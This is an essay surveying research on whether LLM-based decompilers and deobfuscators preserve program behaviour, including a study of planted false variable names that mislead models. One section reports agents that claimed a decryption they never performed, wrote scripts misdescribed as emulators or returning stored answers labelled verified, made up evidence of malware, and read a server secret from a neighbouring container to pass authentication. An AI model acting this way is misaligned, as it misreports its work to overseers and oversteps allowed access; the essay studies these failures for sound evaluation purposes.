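Liu and colleagues' study, published in September 2026, is the most thorough test of whether decompiled code behaves like the original. Their framework, Decompile-Diverge, works in four steps:

1. It generates a driver, a small program that calls the original function with data from a file.
2. A fuzzer runs the original function and builds up a set of inputs. This set is final before any recovered code runs.
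3. The recovered function takes the original's place and runs on the same inputs.
4. The framework compares the return values, the bytes each function wrote and the program's global variables. A separate build detects crashes and hangs.

The comparison leaves out the heap, the stack and the registers, because their layout can change when a program is rebuilt. It also masks pointer values. For functions from real projects, a difference counts only if it recurs in four more runs. These rules reduce false alarms but miss some real differences, so the reported agreement rates are upper limits.

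The tests cover 3,089 functions: 2,511 from four established benchmarks, 291 from libraries on GitHub, and 287 with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. On average, the test inputs executed 90% of the lines in the GitHub functions and 84% in the vulnerable ones.

One benchmark function, `decode6`, converts a cell's number into *x* and *y* coordinates on a grid. The cells are numbered in vertical bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. On a grid with 16 columns and 8 rows, the two full bands hold 2 × 6 × 8 = 96 cells, and the last band is 4 columns wide. Cell 100 is therefore 4 cells into the last band, at the start of its second row, and the original function returns (12, 6) for it.

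The code recovered by SK2Decompile uses one variable for both the width of a full band, which is always 6, and the width of the current band. In the last band this variable becomes 4, so the code calculates the size of the two full bands as 2 × 4 × 8 = 64 cells and returns (8, −2), which is in a row that does not exist.

Another system, LLM4Decompile, replaced a division in the same function with a multiplication that overflows on very large grids. Both versions passed all ten of the benchmark's tests, in which every argument lies between 0 and 124 and no cell falls in the last band. On 100 generated inputs, SK2Decompile's version matched the original on 70 and LLM4Decompile's on 66, while the raw output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched on all 100. The failure rate of about a third applies to this set of inputs, not to everyday use. SK2Decompile's error affects even small grids, whereas the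 published example of LLM4Decompile's error requires a grid 10 billion columns wide.

Across the established benchmarks, 12,133 recovered functions passed every supplied test, but 4.9% of them behaved differently from the original on the generated inputs. About three quarters of those gave a different result without crashing. Among 15,379 functions checked both ways, 1.2% failed a supplied test but matched the original on every generated input, so using both kinds of test catches more errors than using either alone.

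### More code that compiles, less code that agrees

The GitHub functions came without tests, so most developers could have checked little more than whether the recovered code compiled. The table shows the two conventional decompilers, three systems that refine the decompilers' pseudo-C, and one model in two roles. Percentages are of all 291 functions, including those whose recovered code did not compile.

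| System | Input | Compiles | Matches the original | Differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | Machine code | 75% | 74% | 1% |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra's pseudo-C | 90% | 62% | 28% |
| DeGPT, running on Qwen3.6 | Ghidra's pseudo-C | 74% | 69% | 5% |
| Hex-Rays | Machine code | 81% | 78% | 3% |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays' pseudo-C | 80% | 71% | 9% |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays' pseudo-C | 41% | 32% | 9% |
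| GLM-5.2 | Assembly | 41% | 28% | 13% |

LLM4Decompile is the strongest refiner by compilation rate. It raised the share of Ghidra's decompiled functions that compile from 75% to 90%, but the share that match the original fell from 74% to 62%. Nearly all of Ghidra's compiled functions matched, compared with 179 of LLM4Decompile's 261 (69%). Refinement fixed 42 functions that had not matched the original, but broke 77 that had.

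None of the refiners matched more GitHub functions than the decompiler it started from. DeGPT came close by editing the pseudo-C lightly and keeping most placeholders. The much newer GLM-5.2 lost less than LLM4Decompile, which dates from 2024, but it still lost 7 points. The study did not test the leading commercial models of 2026, so it can't show whether they have the same problem.

Refinement looks better in one respect on the vulnerable functions. These depend heavily on types defined by their own projects, and Ghidra's output compiled for only 30% of them. LLM4Decompile raised this to 64%, and the share that matched the original rose from 27% to 38%.

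But 25 of the 287 functions (8.7%, or 14% of the 183 that compiled) no longer crashed on the input known to trigger the vulnerability. When GLM-5.2 worked directly from assembly, 11 of the 66 functions that compiled stopped crashing, compared with none in Ghidra's output and three in Hex-Rays'.

As in translation, the definition of equivalence permits many of these changes because such crashes often come from undefined behavior, but an auditor needs to see the flaw. For example, a function might store a length in a 16-bit integer, so that 65,540 becomes 4 and the function reserves too little memory. If the model declares an ordinary `int` instead, the length stays at 65,540, and the auditor sees safe code where the real program has a vulnerability.

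### Other processors and other methods

Nearly all earlier evaluations of model-based decompilers used programs compiled for one processor family, x86-64. In October 2026, Kohli and colleagues tested a much wider range. They compiled 500 C functions for nine kinds of processor at five levels of optimization, with and without symbol names, which gave 45,000 samples. They then compared eight configurations of published methods:

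| Method | Compiles with its caller | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64% | 58% |
| FidelityGPT | 47% | 35% |
| SK2Decompile | 53% | 33% |
| LLM4Decompile, from Ghidra's pseudo-C | 42% | 26% |
| DeGPT | 30% | 25% |
| SCCDEC | 18% | 7% |
| LLM4Decompile, from assembly | 14% | 5% |
| Nova | 9% | 3% |

The first column sets a stricter standard than usual. A function may compile by itself but not in the program that calls it, because the model got the number or types of the function's arguments wrong. Kohli and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether recovered code compiles together with its caller.

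Agent4Decompile, which sends compilation and execution errors back to the model for repair, was clearly the most accurate. But its output was hardly more readable than the raw pseudo-C, gaining 0.05 on a readability index, compared with 0.42 for FidelityGPT.

The bottom three configurations all work from assembly, which varies much more between processors than pseudo-C does. More aggressive optimization lowered accuracy, while removing symbol names mainly hurt readability. The models also did much worse on languages other than C.

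The second column relies on ExeBench, the benchmark `decode6` came from, and on a fixed set of tests. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that some functions that passed those tests would fail on new inputs.

### Deobfuscating JavaScript and C

Deobfuscation also raises the question of whether cleaner code still does what the original did. In *JSDEOBSBENCH*, Chen, Jin and Lin (2025) applied seven kinds of obfuscation, separately and in combination, to 1,298 JavaScript solutions to programming problems, producing 36,260 programs. They tested six models and two rule-based tools, Synchrony and JS-deobfuscator. They counted a result as correct if it passed all the tests for the original problem.

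They also obfuscated malicious programs. These have no tests, so they compared recorded behavior, such as files written and web addresses requested. The simplification score is the average reduction in the number of operators and operands.

| System | Correct, ordinary programs | Simplification, ordinary programs | Correct, malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 38% | 7.7% |
| Codestral 22B | 84.2% | 36% | 22.2% |
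| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 64.3% | 27% | 25.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 60.1% | 34% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% | 20% | 9.0% |
| Mixtral | 30.0% | 25% | 3.1% |
| Synchrony | 83.5% | 22% | 86.2% |
| JS-deobfuscator | 84.0% | 2% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o looks safer than the rule-based tools in the first column because of one kind of obfuscation, self-defending code, which caused nearly all of the tools' failures. Such code stops working if anyone reformats it, and the tools got only 2 of those 1,298 programs right. They passed almost every test on the other six kinds. Correctness is also not enough to judge a deobfuscator, since JS-deobfuscator preserved behavior while simplifying almost nothing.

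GPT-4o scored low on malware partly because its safety filter rejected many requests. The other models also failed far more often on malware than on ordinary programs. None of these models was reliable enough for an analyst who needs the recovered malware to run, although today's models are much stronger.

Hiding strings was the single obfuscation method that the models found hardest to undo. On average, they got 47% of those programs right, compared with 79% when the obfuscator had only removed spaces and comments. When the obfuscator applied six methods at once, GPT-4o succeeded on about 20% of programs and the other models on about 2%. In one failure that the researchers traced, the original program joined the third, first and second items of a list. The model misread two encoded characters and wrote clean code that joined the items in the order second, first, third.

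Code can score well for readability despite such mistakes. In *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, Feng and Saha (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini, Codestral and the small model Ministral-8B to restore C programs. They used 170 programs, each obfuscated in four ways, including control-flow flattening and opaque predicates. On programs with disguised arithmetic, Ministral's output scored higher for readability than GPT-4.1-mini's (60.9 against 57.5), but it compiled for only 9 of 33 programs, compared with 31 of 32 for GPT-4.1-mini.

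The study aimed to find out whether symbolic execution could help, so some versions of the models also received the conditions and test inputs that the tool KLEE had derived from the original program. For flattened programs, this raised the number of GPT-4.1-mini's outputs that compiled from 25 to 29 of 33 but lowered Codestral's from 31 to 28. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

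The study's "semantic score" rose for all three models with the KLEE data, by about 7 points for GPT-4.1-mini on flattened code, but it is weak evidence that the restored programs behave like the originals. Feng and Saha calculated it by counting the tests KLEE generates for the original and restored programs, without comparing the programs' outputs. A restored program with a reversed comparison has just as many paths as the original, so it could receive full marks.

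### Whether to deobfuscate before translating

Analysts commonly clean up obfuscated code before doing anything else with it. If a model can read the obfuscated version well enough, this extra rewrite is one more chance to introduce an error. Wen, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (September 2026), using seven models to translate short programs from four languages into Python. Each model translated the plain code, the obfuscated code, and its own restored version of the obfuscated code. The table shows pass@1.

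| Model | Plain | Obfuscated | Restored first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1% | 48.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9% | 67.2% | 56.5% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% |

Six of the seven models were less accurate when the code was restored first. In one Java program that added up an array, the restoring model changed the loop's limit from `arr.length` to `arr.length - 1`, which left out the last number. Restoration could also help. GPT-4.1 got a loop condition wrong when it translated a binary search with variables named `a`, `b` and `c`, but translated it correctly once the names `low`, `high` and `mid` were restored.

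Wen and colleagues report that restoration corrected GPT-4.1's results on 69.8% of the programs that obfuscation had caused it to get wrong, and caused it to fail on 8.4% of those it had still got right. They subtract the second percentage from the first and describe the net effect as strongly positive, but the two groups are very different sizes. Of 1,000 programs, at most 100 would be in the first group and between about 830 and 900 in the second, so restoration would correct no more than 70 failures and cause 70 to 76 new ones.

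The size of the overall loss is also uncertain for some models. The study gives GPT-4.1's success rate on restored code separately for programs it had translated correctly from the obfuscated version (91.6%) and for the rest (76.2%). Together these imply

0.900 × 91.6% + 0.100 × 76.2% = 90.1%,

which is no loss at all, instead of the 86.8% in the table. Perhaps the two calculations cover different sets of programs. The same check still shows a loss of at least 5 points for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and CodeLlama-70B, but none for the other four.

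Restoring the code first brought no clear benefit for a strong model, so translating the obfuscated code directly is a reasonable first attempt. The evidence covers only mild obfuscation, such as new names, dead code and missing comments. None of the five obfuscation methods flattened the control flow or hid strings. The problems are also variants of HumanEval, which the models may have memorized.

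### Finding obfuscated names and restoring them

Renaming is the most common obfuscation in Java and Android programs. To reverse it, a model has to find the names the obfuscator changed and then suggest better ones. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) measured these two tasks separately and found that they benefit from different context.

The study used 51 recent Java projects and obfuscated the names in each with three different tools. This gave 175,864 methods, with most methods counted three times, once for each obfuscator. The models were Qwen3-30B, OLMo 3.1 32B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was released in July 2026. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did best. The score for finding obfuscated names is F1, which penalizes both missed names and false alarms. For restoring names, the model received the correct list of obfuscated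 names, and only an exact match with the original counted.

| What DeepSeek-V4-Flash could see | Finding names (F1) | Restoring names exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The method alone | 83% | 9.9% |
| Plus an outline of its class | 81% | 13.5% |
| Plus the full code of its class | 65% | 15.8% |
| Plus the methods that call it or that it calls | 70% | 16.4% |
| The method and code from an automatic search of the project | 66% | 14.3% |
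| The method and one or two lookups chosen by the model | 89% | 12.1% |

For all three models, the lookups worked best for finding names. A model could look up where a name was defined or used, and each lookup returned at most 700 tokens. Showing the model the whole class made it worse at finding names, possibly because the extra code was distracting, but better at restoring them, probably because a field's purpose is clearer from all the places that use it.

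Even in the best case, about five out of six restored names differed from the original. Many were still reasonable, such as `logger` for `log`, so exact matching understates how useful they are. But the model had no way to recover the programmer's choice, and the reader can't tell a recovered name from an invented one. Qwen and OLMo also lost about half of their exact matches when they had to find the names themselves instead of working from the correct lists.

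A smaller test with 100 methods added other obfuscations. Encrypting the strings lowered Qwen's score for finding names from 38.4% to 37.5%, while scrambling the control flow lowered it to 33.9%. In all these tests, the obfuscated names carried no meaning. But if someone plants a false name before obfuscation, the model may recover it and treat it as genuine.

### What agents do with protected binaries

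An agent with a shell can also run the code instead of understanding it. Quarkslab, a security company that designs software protections, described this in 2026 after a couple of weeks of experiments. It gave Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.6 and later with Opus 5, compiled programs containing hidden strings. The agent had to recover the strings and write a script that could recover them independently. The programs used flattened control flow, opaque predicates and disguised arithmetic, and were built for a different processor from the one in the agent's machine.

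The agents found the encoded data and its decoding routine, copied the routine into Python or ran it in an emulator, and printed the result. They never removed the protection. Recovery took about 45 minutes on average. This is a sensible way to extract a string, but it produces no readable version of the program, so success at such a task doesn't show that a model can deobfuscate code faithfully.

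Several successes did not show that the agent had decoded the strings. In one experiment, the researchers left a list of the correct strings in the agent's workspace. The agent found it, returned the right answer and described a decryption it had never carried out. In another, the agent was supposed to get past an Android app's authentication. It noticed that the server was running in a container on the same machine and read the secret there.

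Some of the scripts misrepresented how the agent had found the answer. One was described at the top as emulating the binary, but it contained no emulator and only printed the string. The agent had actually extracted five tables from the program and discovered that a complicated formula always gave the same result. Another script had a fallback that returned a stored answer labeled as verified. A tester can expose such scripts by rebuilding the program with different strings and running them again, since a script that returns a stored answer will then be wrong.

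Ordinary clues also misled the agents. One filename contained `sh2`, which stood for "string hider, version 2". The agent took it for the SH-2, a processor from the 1990s, and looked for a tool to decode its instructions. In other sessions, the program checked whether it was running in a debugger or emulator, and the agent concluded from this that the program was malware. The agent kept this view in later steps and sometimes made up evidence for it. Quarkslab doesn't report how many sessions had these errors, but its researchers noticed that the agents' reports sounded equally confident whether the conclusion was right or invented.

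## Wrong names that survive deobfuscation

When an obfuscator replaces a name with a meaningless one, a model can only guess the original. But some names survive in encoded form because the program needs them at run time. Anyone who wants to mislead an analyst can put a false name in the source code before obfuscating it, leaving the model to decode that name. Guzmán Lorenzo's April 2026 study, the source of the earlier `attraction` example, tested how Claude Opus 4.6 handles such names.

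The automated part of the study consisted of 192 runs under 50 conditions. Each run was a single request, with no tools and no earlier conversation. Of these, 183 used Opus 4.6 and nine used the smaller Haiku 4.5. Guzmán Lorenzo also ran 28 exploratory sessions, mostly single trials done by hand in the coding agent Claude Code.

### How a false name gets through

The first program draws a network by simulating forces. All the points repel each other, links pull connected points together like springs, and damping slows the points until they settle. Guzmán Lorenzo named the repelling force `attraction` and the damping `amplification`, then obfuscated the code.

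JavaScript looks up a setting such as `config.attraction` by its name at run time. The obfuscator used here kept these names but moved them into an encoded string table. In simplified form, the result looks like this:

```javascript
const t = ["YXR0cmFjdGlvbg==", "YW1wbGlmaWNhdGlvbg=="];
const c = { [atob(t[0])]: 4000, [atob(t[1])]: 0.92 };
f = c[atob(t[0])] / (d * d);
v = v * c[atob(t[1])];
```

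The function `atob` decodes the two strings to `attraction` and `amplification`. The last line multiplies a speed by 0.92, which reduces it by 8%, so the arithmetic contradicts the name `amplification`. A typical answer from the model keeps both names and explains them correctly:

```javascript
const config = {
  attraction: 4000,      // Repulsion force strength
  amplification: 0.92    // Velocity damping
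};
```

The second program, about 110 lines long, finds a short route across a grid with the A* algorithm. A* keeps an open set of cells to explore next and a closed set of cells it has finished with. It ranks cells by their f-score, which is the distance traveled so far (the g-score) plus an estimate of the distance left. Guzmán Lorenzo called the estimate `penalty` and the neighboring cells `ancestors`, and swapped the names of the two sets and of the two scores.

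### What the four labels record

A script took the code blocks from each answer and searched them for the false names and the correct ones. There are four possible outcomes:

| Label | False name in the code | Correct name in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Propagated | yes | no |
| Flagged | yes | yes |
| Corrected | no | yes |
| Absent | no | no |

The label "flagged" means only that both the wrong name and the correct one appeared, not necessarily that the model warned the reader. The correct word might be in a comment that points out the error, or it might belong to a different variable.

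In one set of five runs with the ordinary request, all five answers contained `attraction`, `amplification` and `damping`, but only one contained `repulsion`. All five count as "flagged" because each had both a false name and a correct one, even though in four of them the script found no correct alternative to `attraction` anywhere in the code.

A search for words has other limits. It can't detect the swapped names in the A* program, because `openSet` and `closedSet` both belong in a correct version. In the force simulation, `attraction` would be a fair name for the pull of the springs. However, Claude Code used none of the false names in the one exploratory session where it deobfuscated a version with true names.

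If anything, the script seems to undercount. Guzmán Lorenzo had Haiku 4.5 look for `attraction` and `amplification` in 20 answers without showing it the script's results. Haiku and the script agreed on 17. In the other three, Haiku found `attraction` where the script had missed it.

### False names under an ordinary request

When asked only to deobfuscate the code, Opus 4.6 kept at least one false name in all eight baseline runs on the force simulation and all five on the A* program.

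Light obfuscation was enough to produce this result. Both `attraction` and `amplification` survived in all five runs when the names were in a simple text encoding and part of the control flow was scrambled. They did so again when Guzmán Lorenzo added self-defending code. `amplification` disappeared only under the heaviest setting, where `attraction` still survived.

In two exploratory sessions, Claude Code received unobfuscated programs, one with four false names and the other with five, and kept none of the false names. In a third session, it received an obfuscated program with about ten false names and kept them all. This contrast is worth following up, but it is not a measured effect, because these are single sessions with different sets of names and their transcripts are not public.

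### Warnings failed, a different task worked

Guzmán Lorenzo then tried four prompts that told the model to check the names, the strongest of which explicitly warned that they might be adversarial. False names remained in all 12 runs, three per prompt. The model took an average of 52.6 seconds on these requests, compared with 36.6 for the baseline. Shen and colleagues likewise found that changing the prompt did not stop misleading names from influencing older models.

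Changing the task had a much larger effect. The table shows how many of five answers contained each name when the task was to deobfuscate the force simulation, rewrite it with correct names, or write a fresh implementation.

| Request | `attraction` (false) | `repulsion` (correct) | `amplification` (false) | `damping` (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite with correct names | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
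| Write a fresh implementation | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A drop from five of five to one of five has a p-value of about 0.048 by Fisher's exact test, and a drop from five of five to zero has a p-value of about 0.008. On the A* program, the request for a fresh implementation also removed the false names in all five runs. The wording's effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, at least for these two programs.

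When asked for correct names, the model used `repulsion` in all five answers but still included `attraction` in four of them. The counts don't show whether it used both names in working code, which would confuse a reader, or mentioned the old name in a comment, such as `repulsion: 4000, // stored as "attraction"`, which would be an excellent answer.

A fresh implementation might also have changed the program. To check this, Guzmán Lorenzo looked in the fresh versions of the simulation for four numerical settings and four formulas, including those for the inverse-square repulsion and the springs. A similar check on the A* program covered the distance estimate, the two sets, the scores and three fixed values. The fresh versions of both programs preserved all of these items.

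This is weaker evidence than differential fuzzing. A new A* program could contain every listed part and still return a different route than the original when two routes are equally short. The settings may also have lost their original names, which matters if saved files use those names.

A small pilot tested whether a second model could correct the wrong names afterwards. Fresh instances of Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 received the deobfuscated code, with its wrong names and correct comments, and were asked to verify each name. Each model identified the wrong names in two of three runs, but neither removed them all from the code in any run. This code was readable, so the result is hard to reconcile with the exploratory sessions in which the agent corrected every name. The request for verification may explain the difference, and the models may also have treated the code as finished.

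### Which false names the model kept

Perhaps the model kept `attraction` because it is a plausible word in a physics program. Guzmán Lorenzo first explored this by replacing all the names with terms from other subjects:

| False name | What it named | Subject of the new names | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| `attraction` | repulsion | physics | 8 of 8 |
| `decay` | damping | overlapping subjects | 3 of 3 |
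| `velocity` | repulsion | game development | 6 of 8 |
| `yield` | repulsion | finance | 3 of 5 |
| `acceleration` | damping | game development | 0 of 8 |
| `inductance` | repulsion | engineering | 0 of 5 |

Some of these counts are hard to interpret. `decay` is a reasonable name for a factor that shrinks a speed at each step, so keeping it is hardly a mistake. `velocity` belongs in almost any program about moving points, so the script may have counted correct uses of it.

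A wrong name does not need a plausible meaning to survive. In the controls described earlier, `combustion` survived among other unrelated names. The model also kept `combustion` in five of five runs when only two names were unrelated to the program. The result was the same in the A* program, where `invoice` was the name for the distance estimate.

The model corrected the full set of engineering names every time. In one exploratory session, it also replaced a full set of names taken from malware.

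### Correct comments beside wrong names

The model paired a wrong name with a correct description in 15 of the 17 runs that Guzmán Lorenzo checked for this. If this holds up, it is the study's most interesting result. When a model predicts a program's output, a false name may mislead it into giving the wrong answer. Here the name evidently did not mislead the model about what the code did, because its description matched the arithmetic. It used the wrong name anyway, so better understanding of the code would not have solved the problem.

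However, the figure depends on Guzmán Lorenzo's own unblinded scoring. Haiku's check covered only whether names were present, so it does not support this count. Even if every judgment was right, 15 of 17 is consistent with a true rate from about 64% to 99%. The raw outputs are public, so a second reader could settle the scoring question with little effort.

### A constant copied from readable code

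In another exploratory session, the program defined a constant `TAU` as 6.283. Tau is a common name for 2π, which is about 6.283185. Claude Code corrected false names in readable code but copied this number unchanged.

Guzmán Lorenzo counts this as a successful manipulation and suggests that it may be a more practical attack than false names. By the standard of behavioral equivalence, though, the model was right, because the original program calculates with 6.283 and substituting 2π would slightly change the results. An arc drawn with 6.283 stops about 0.01 degrees short of a full circle, too little to see, but an error like this can build up in a long simulation.

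The name `TAU` is still slightly misleading, because the number is less precise than a reader would expect from the name. The best rewrite would keep the number and mention the difference. This was a single session, so we don't know how often a model would copy such a constant.

### Three possible explanations

Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that a model asked to deobfuscate code carries over the decoded names as if translating a text, and uses comments as translator's notes. This would explain why the model keeps unrelated names like `combustion`, why its comments are correct, and why the false names mostly disappear when it writes a fresh implementation. But a fresh implementation also gives the model more freedom and makes renaming easier, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Copying alone also can't explain why the model corrected the engineering names when it was still asked to deobfuscate.

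**Trust in decoded text.** Obfuscation makes the operations harder to follow, so a name recovered from the string table may look to a model like the most reliable information available. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* (2026) concludes from the experiments described earlier that agents trust hints too readily, especially hints that take some effort to uncover, such as strings hidden by a weak cipher. This gives the idea some informal support, but Quarkslab did not compare hidden hints with visible ones in a controlled test.

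The correct comments are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because a model that trusted `attraction` as a description would have described an attracting force. The model may have trusted the word only as the program's real label. But when the request for a fresh implementation supplied the same encoded names, the model dropped them, and trust in the names can't explain that.

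The model may respond to the names as a set. When they all belong to the wrong subject, such as electrical engineering names in code that simulates forces, the mismatch is obvious and the model replaces them. A random mixture suggests no other subject, so the model keeps the names. This explanation fits the results for the engineering and malware names. It fits the game-development names less well, since `velocity` and `acceleration` came from the same set, but `velocity` survived in six runs and `acceleration` in none. Unless the count for `velocity` is inflated, the model must also have treated individual names differently.

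Most likely, the first and third explanations are both right, and the model copies names by default when asked to restore code but stops when the whole set looks foreign. This is a guess based on two programs. Guzmán Lorenzo proposes a more direct test: give the model two string tables, one with false names and one with correct names, and see which it uses. It would also help to test the same false names in readable and obfuscated code, with both wordings of the request, because no experiment in the study varies both the form of the code and the wording.

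### Whether keeping the name is a mistake

The names in the string table were in the original program. Someone who asks for deobfuscation wants the obfuscator's work undone. The setting was called `attraction` before obfuscation, so a model that writes `repulsion` instead has changed the source rather than recovered it faithfully.

Research on deobfuscation normally aims to recover the original names, even bad ones. Queyrut and colleagues score restored names against a private record of the originals, made during obfuscation. A model that improved a bad original name would lose credit on their exact-match measure. Restoring the original names also keeps saved files readable and can help a malware analyst link one sample to another.

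This objection is largely right about the baseline results. In the 13 baseline runs, the model kept the names it found, which is a defensible choice when nobody has asked for anything else, so these runs should not count as failures.

It is less convincing for the other requests. When users warn that the names may be adversarial, they are asking whether the names are true, yet the false names stayed in the code in those 12 runs. A request for correct names doesn't ask the model to keep the originals, but `attraction` still appeared in four of five answers.

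Even under the ordinary request, a model that keeps a wrong name can still describe the setting correctly in a comment, such as "Repulsion force strength". But that comment doesn't indicate that the name is wrong, and it appears only where the setting is defined. A reader who comes across `config.attraction` 300 lines later won't see it, and a tool that extracts a list of settings may drop it.

### Misled readers and changed behavior

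A false name that survives deobfuscation, such as `attraction`, doesn't change what the program does when it runs, so no test of behavior will catch it. The reordered list that Chen and colleagues traced, however, made the program print the wrong text, so any test with three different items would catch it.

Only one of Guzmán Lorenzo's sessions clearly produced a program that didn't work. Claude Code spent over three hours and 137 tool calls reconstructing a 1,500-line program, and the result did not run. All 20 of the program's parameters had false names, but it also had nested layers of obfuscation and decoy code that looked like malware, so the session is weak evidence about the effect of the names.

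A false name causes harm when somebody relies on it. Suppose a developer wants the points in the network to spread out. The developer believes that `attraction: 4000` pulls them together and lowers the number, but the number sets the strength of the repulsion, so the points move closer.

Experiments with people show that such mistakes are realistic. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025), Yang, Grandel and colleagues gave four decompiled functions to 40 people with reverse-engineering experience. Participants saw each function either as plain output from the decompiler Hex-Rays or with names and types suggested by DIRTY, a machine-learning tool.

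One function visits every node of a tree and calls another function at each. DIRTY recognized that one argument was a function but put that label on the wrong argument. Nearly half of the people who saw its suggestions then matched the arguments to their purposes incorrectly, whereas almost everyone with the plain output got them right (p = 0.011). Readers could have found the error in the code, because one line calls the argument that DIRTY had labeled as ordinary data. Participants who answered correctly said they had looked at how the code used each argument, while those who answered incorrectly had mostly relied on the names and types.

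Across all eight questions, DIRTY's suggestions made no significant difference to accuracy or speed, although people preferred its names to the decompiler's placeholders. Participants who answered incorrectly tended to rate its types as more helpful. Similarity to the original names did not predict how well people understood the code, which is a reason to be careful with scores based on that similarity.

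Names chosen by a program's own developers can also mislead. For *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six methods from popular Java libraries. For three methods, developers who saw the original variable names understood the code significantly faster than those who started with single letters. For two others, the original names misled people. Two of the four developers who saw the original names misunderstood a method that replaces individual characters, because its parameters `searchChars` and `replaceChars` suggested an ordinary search and replace. Everyone who started with single letters understood it correctly.

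Avidan and Feitelson noticed those methods' bad names only during the experiment. The groups were tiny, and the developers who started with single letters saw the real names later in the session. Still, like the larger study, the experiment showed that a plausible wrong name can be worse than none.

Neither experiment showed people a wrong name next to a correct comment, the combination that Opus 4.6 produced. A correct comment probably helps people who read it, but nobody has measured how much.

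### How far the results reach

Most of the 192 runs repeat requests on variants of the same two programs, so they are much better evidence of how consistently Opus 4.6 treats those programs than of how it treats other code. The groups are also very small. A result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, and three out of three with a rate as low as 29%.

The study was not preregistered, and Guzmán Lorenzo designed later experiments after seeing the results of earlier ones. This is normal in exploratory work, but it raises the risk that some findings are chance patterns, particularly in the comparison of subjects. The author also has a stake in the result, because Guzmán Lorenzo runs the website kieleth.com, and the 1,500-line program in the long reconstruction attempt is that site's code, protected with this kind of defense. The controlled experiments used separate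 programs written for the purpose.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication on a later Claude model or a model from another company. The closest evidence on other models is in *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro on 24 reverse-engineering puzzles from 2025 competitions, in which the agent has to find a secret string in a compiled program. Some puzzles contained misleading function names, decoy functions or other false clues.

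Such clues misled agents from both companies. In one puzzle, the program used the cipher XTEA but contained constants that resembled those of other ciphers. In several runs, agents settled on the wrong cipher and kept working from it. In another puzzle, agents analyzed a decoy function that never runs and derived a false solution from it. When later evidence contradicted an early clue, agents tended to explain the evidence away.

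Both puzzles also used other protections, so it is hard to say how much the false clues contributed. Every agent took 12 minutes or less to solve a puzzle that relied on misdirection alone. An agent in such a contest also learns that it is wrong when the program rejects its answer, but a model that writes `attraction` gets no such signal. The puzzles therefore show that false clues can mislead agents from more than one company, but not whether those agents would keep a planted name.

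Guzmán Lorenzo has published the test programs, the raw outputs of the automated runs and the scoring scripts. Repeating the central comparison on a current model would take 20 requests, five for each wording on each program.

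## Limiting what a misleading cue can change

A false name can damage a program only if the model sees the name and is free to edit the code. Some remedies hide the name or restrict the model's edits, and others check the result afterwards. Hardly anyone has tested these remedies on rewriting tasks with deliberately false names, so most of the evidence comes from related problems.

### Before the rewrite: hiding names and comments

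The most direct remedy is to give the model a version of the program with neutral names and no comments. A tool parses the code, replaces each identifier with a placeholder such as `v1`, and uses a saved map to restore the original names after the rewrite. Chakraborty and colleagues built such a tool for translation, to save tokens. Their tool doesn't replace words with a fixed meaning, such as `self` and `print`, or names that are already as short as their placeholders. A defensive version should replace those short names too, because a short false name can do as much harm as a long one.

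The map has to stay out of the prompt. *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification* (2026) describes a variant that includes the map in the prompt so that the model can still use the descriptive names. This makes sense for saving tokens, but it would also show the model any false names.

Neutral names can remove most of the harm. In Shen and colleagues' completion test, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did far better with placeholders than with false names. In *NameTrap*, the coding agent Codex wrote insecure code in 24.7% of cases when an attacker had chosen the names and in 3.9% when the names were neutral. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), removing comments stopped every attack that relied on them, but it had no effect on attacks through identifiers and changed the models' verdicts on clean code.

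The cost is that most names are true, and hiding them takes away useful information. Let *O*, *N* and *M* again be the success rates with original, neutral and misleading names, and let *q* be the share of programs whose names mislead. Hiding all names gains *N* − *M* on those programs and loses *O* − *N* on the rest, so it raises the overall success rate only if

*q* > (*O* − *N*) / (*O* − *M*).

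With the rates from the earlier 200-program example (90%, 84% and 76%), the threshold is 6/14, or 43%. Few ordinary projects have that many misleading names. But if a model does as well with placeholders as with the original names, as DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did, the threshold is zero or lower. The effect therefore has to be measured for each model and task. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o mini, placeholders raised the success rate in some cases and lowered it in others, including a drop from 25.0% to 20.3% on 416 C++ programs of at least 4,000 tokens.

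The formula also treats all errors alike. Errors that agree with a false name are harder for a reviewer to notice, so a team may accept a few more ordinary errors to avoid them. This applies especially to code from an untrusted source, where someone may have chosen the names to mislead.

Removing comments can also delete requirements. Suppose that `highest_price` has this comment:

```python
# Prices are in cents. Callers treat an IndexError as "out of stock".
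```

Nothing in the function itself shows that anyone relies on the error type, so without the comment, a model has no reason to avoid `min`, which raises a `ValueError` on an empty list. A person should therefore read the comments first and put any real requirements into the request. The tool can't remove strings, because the program may print them or use them to look something up, so a misleading message in a string will still reach the model.

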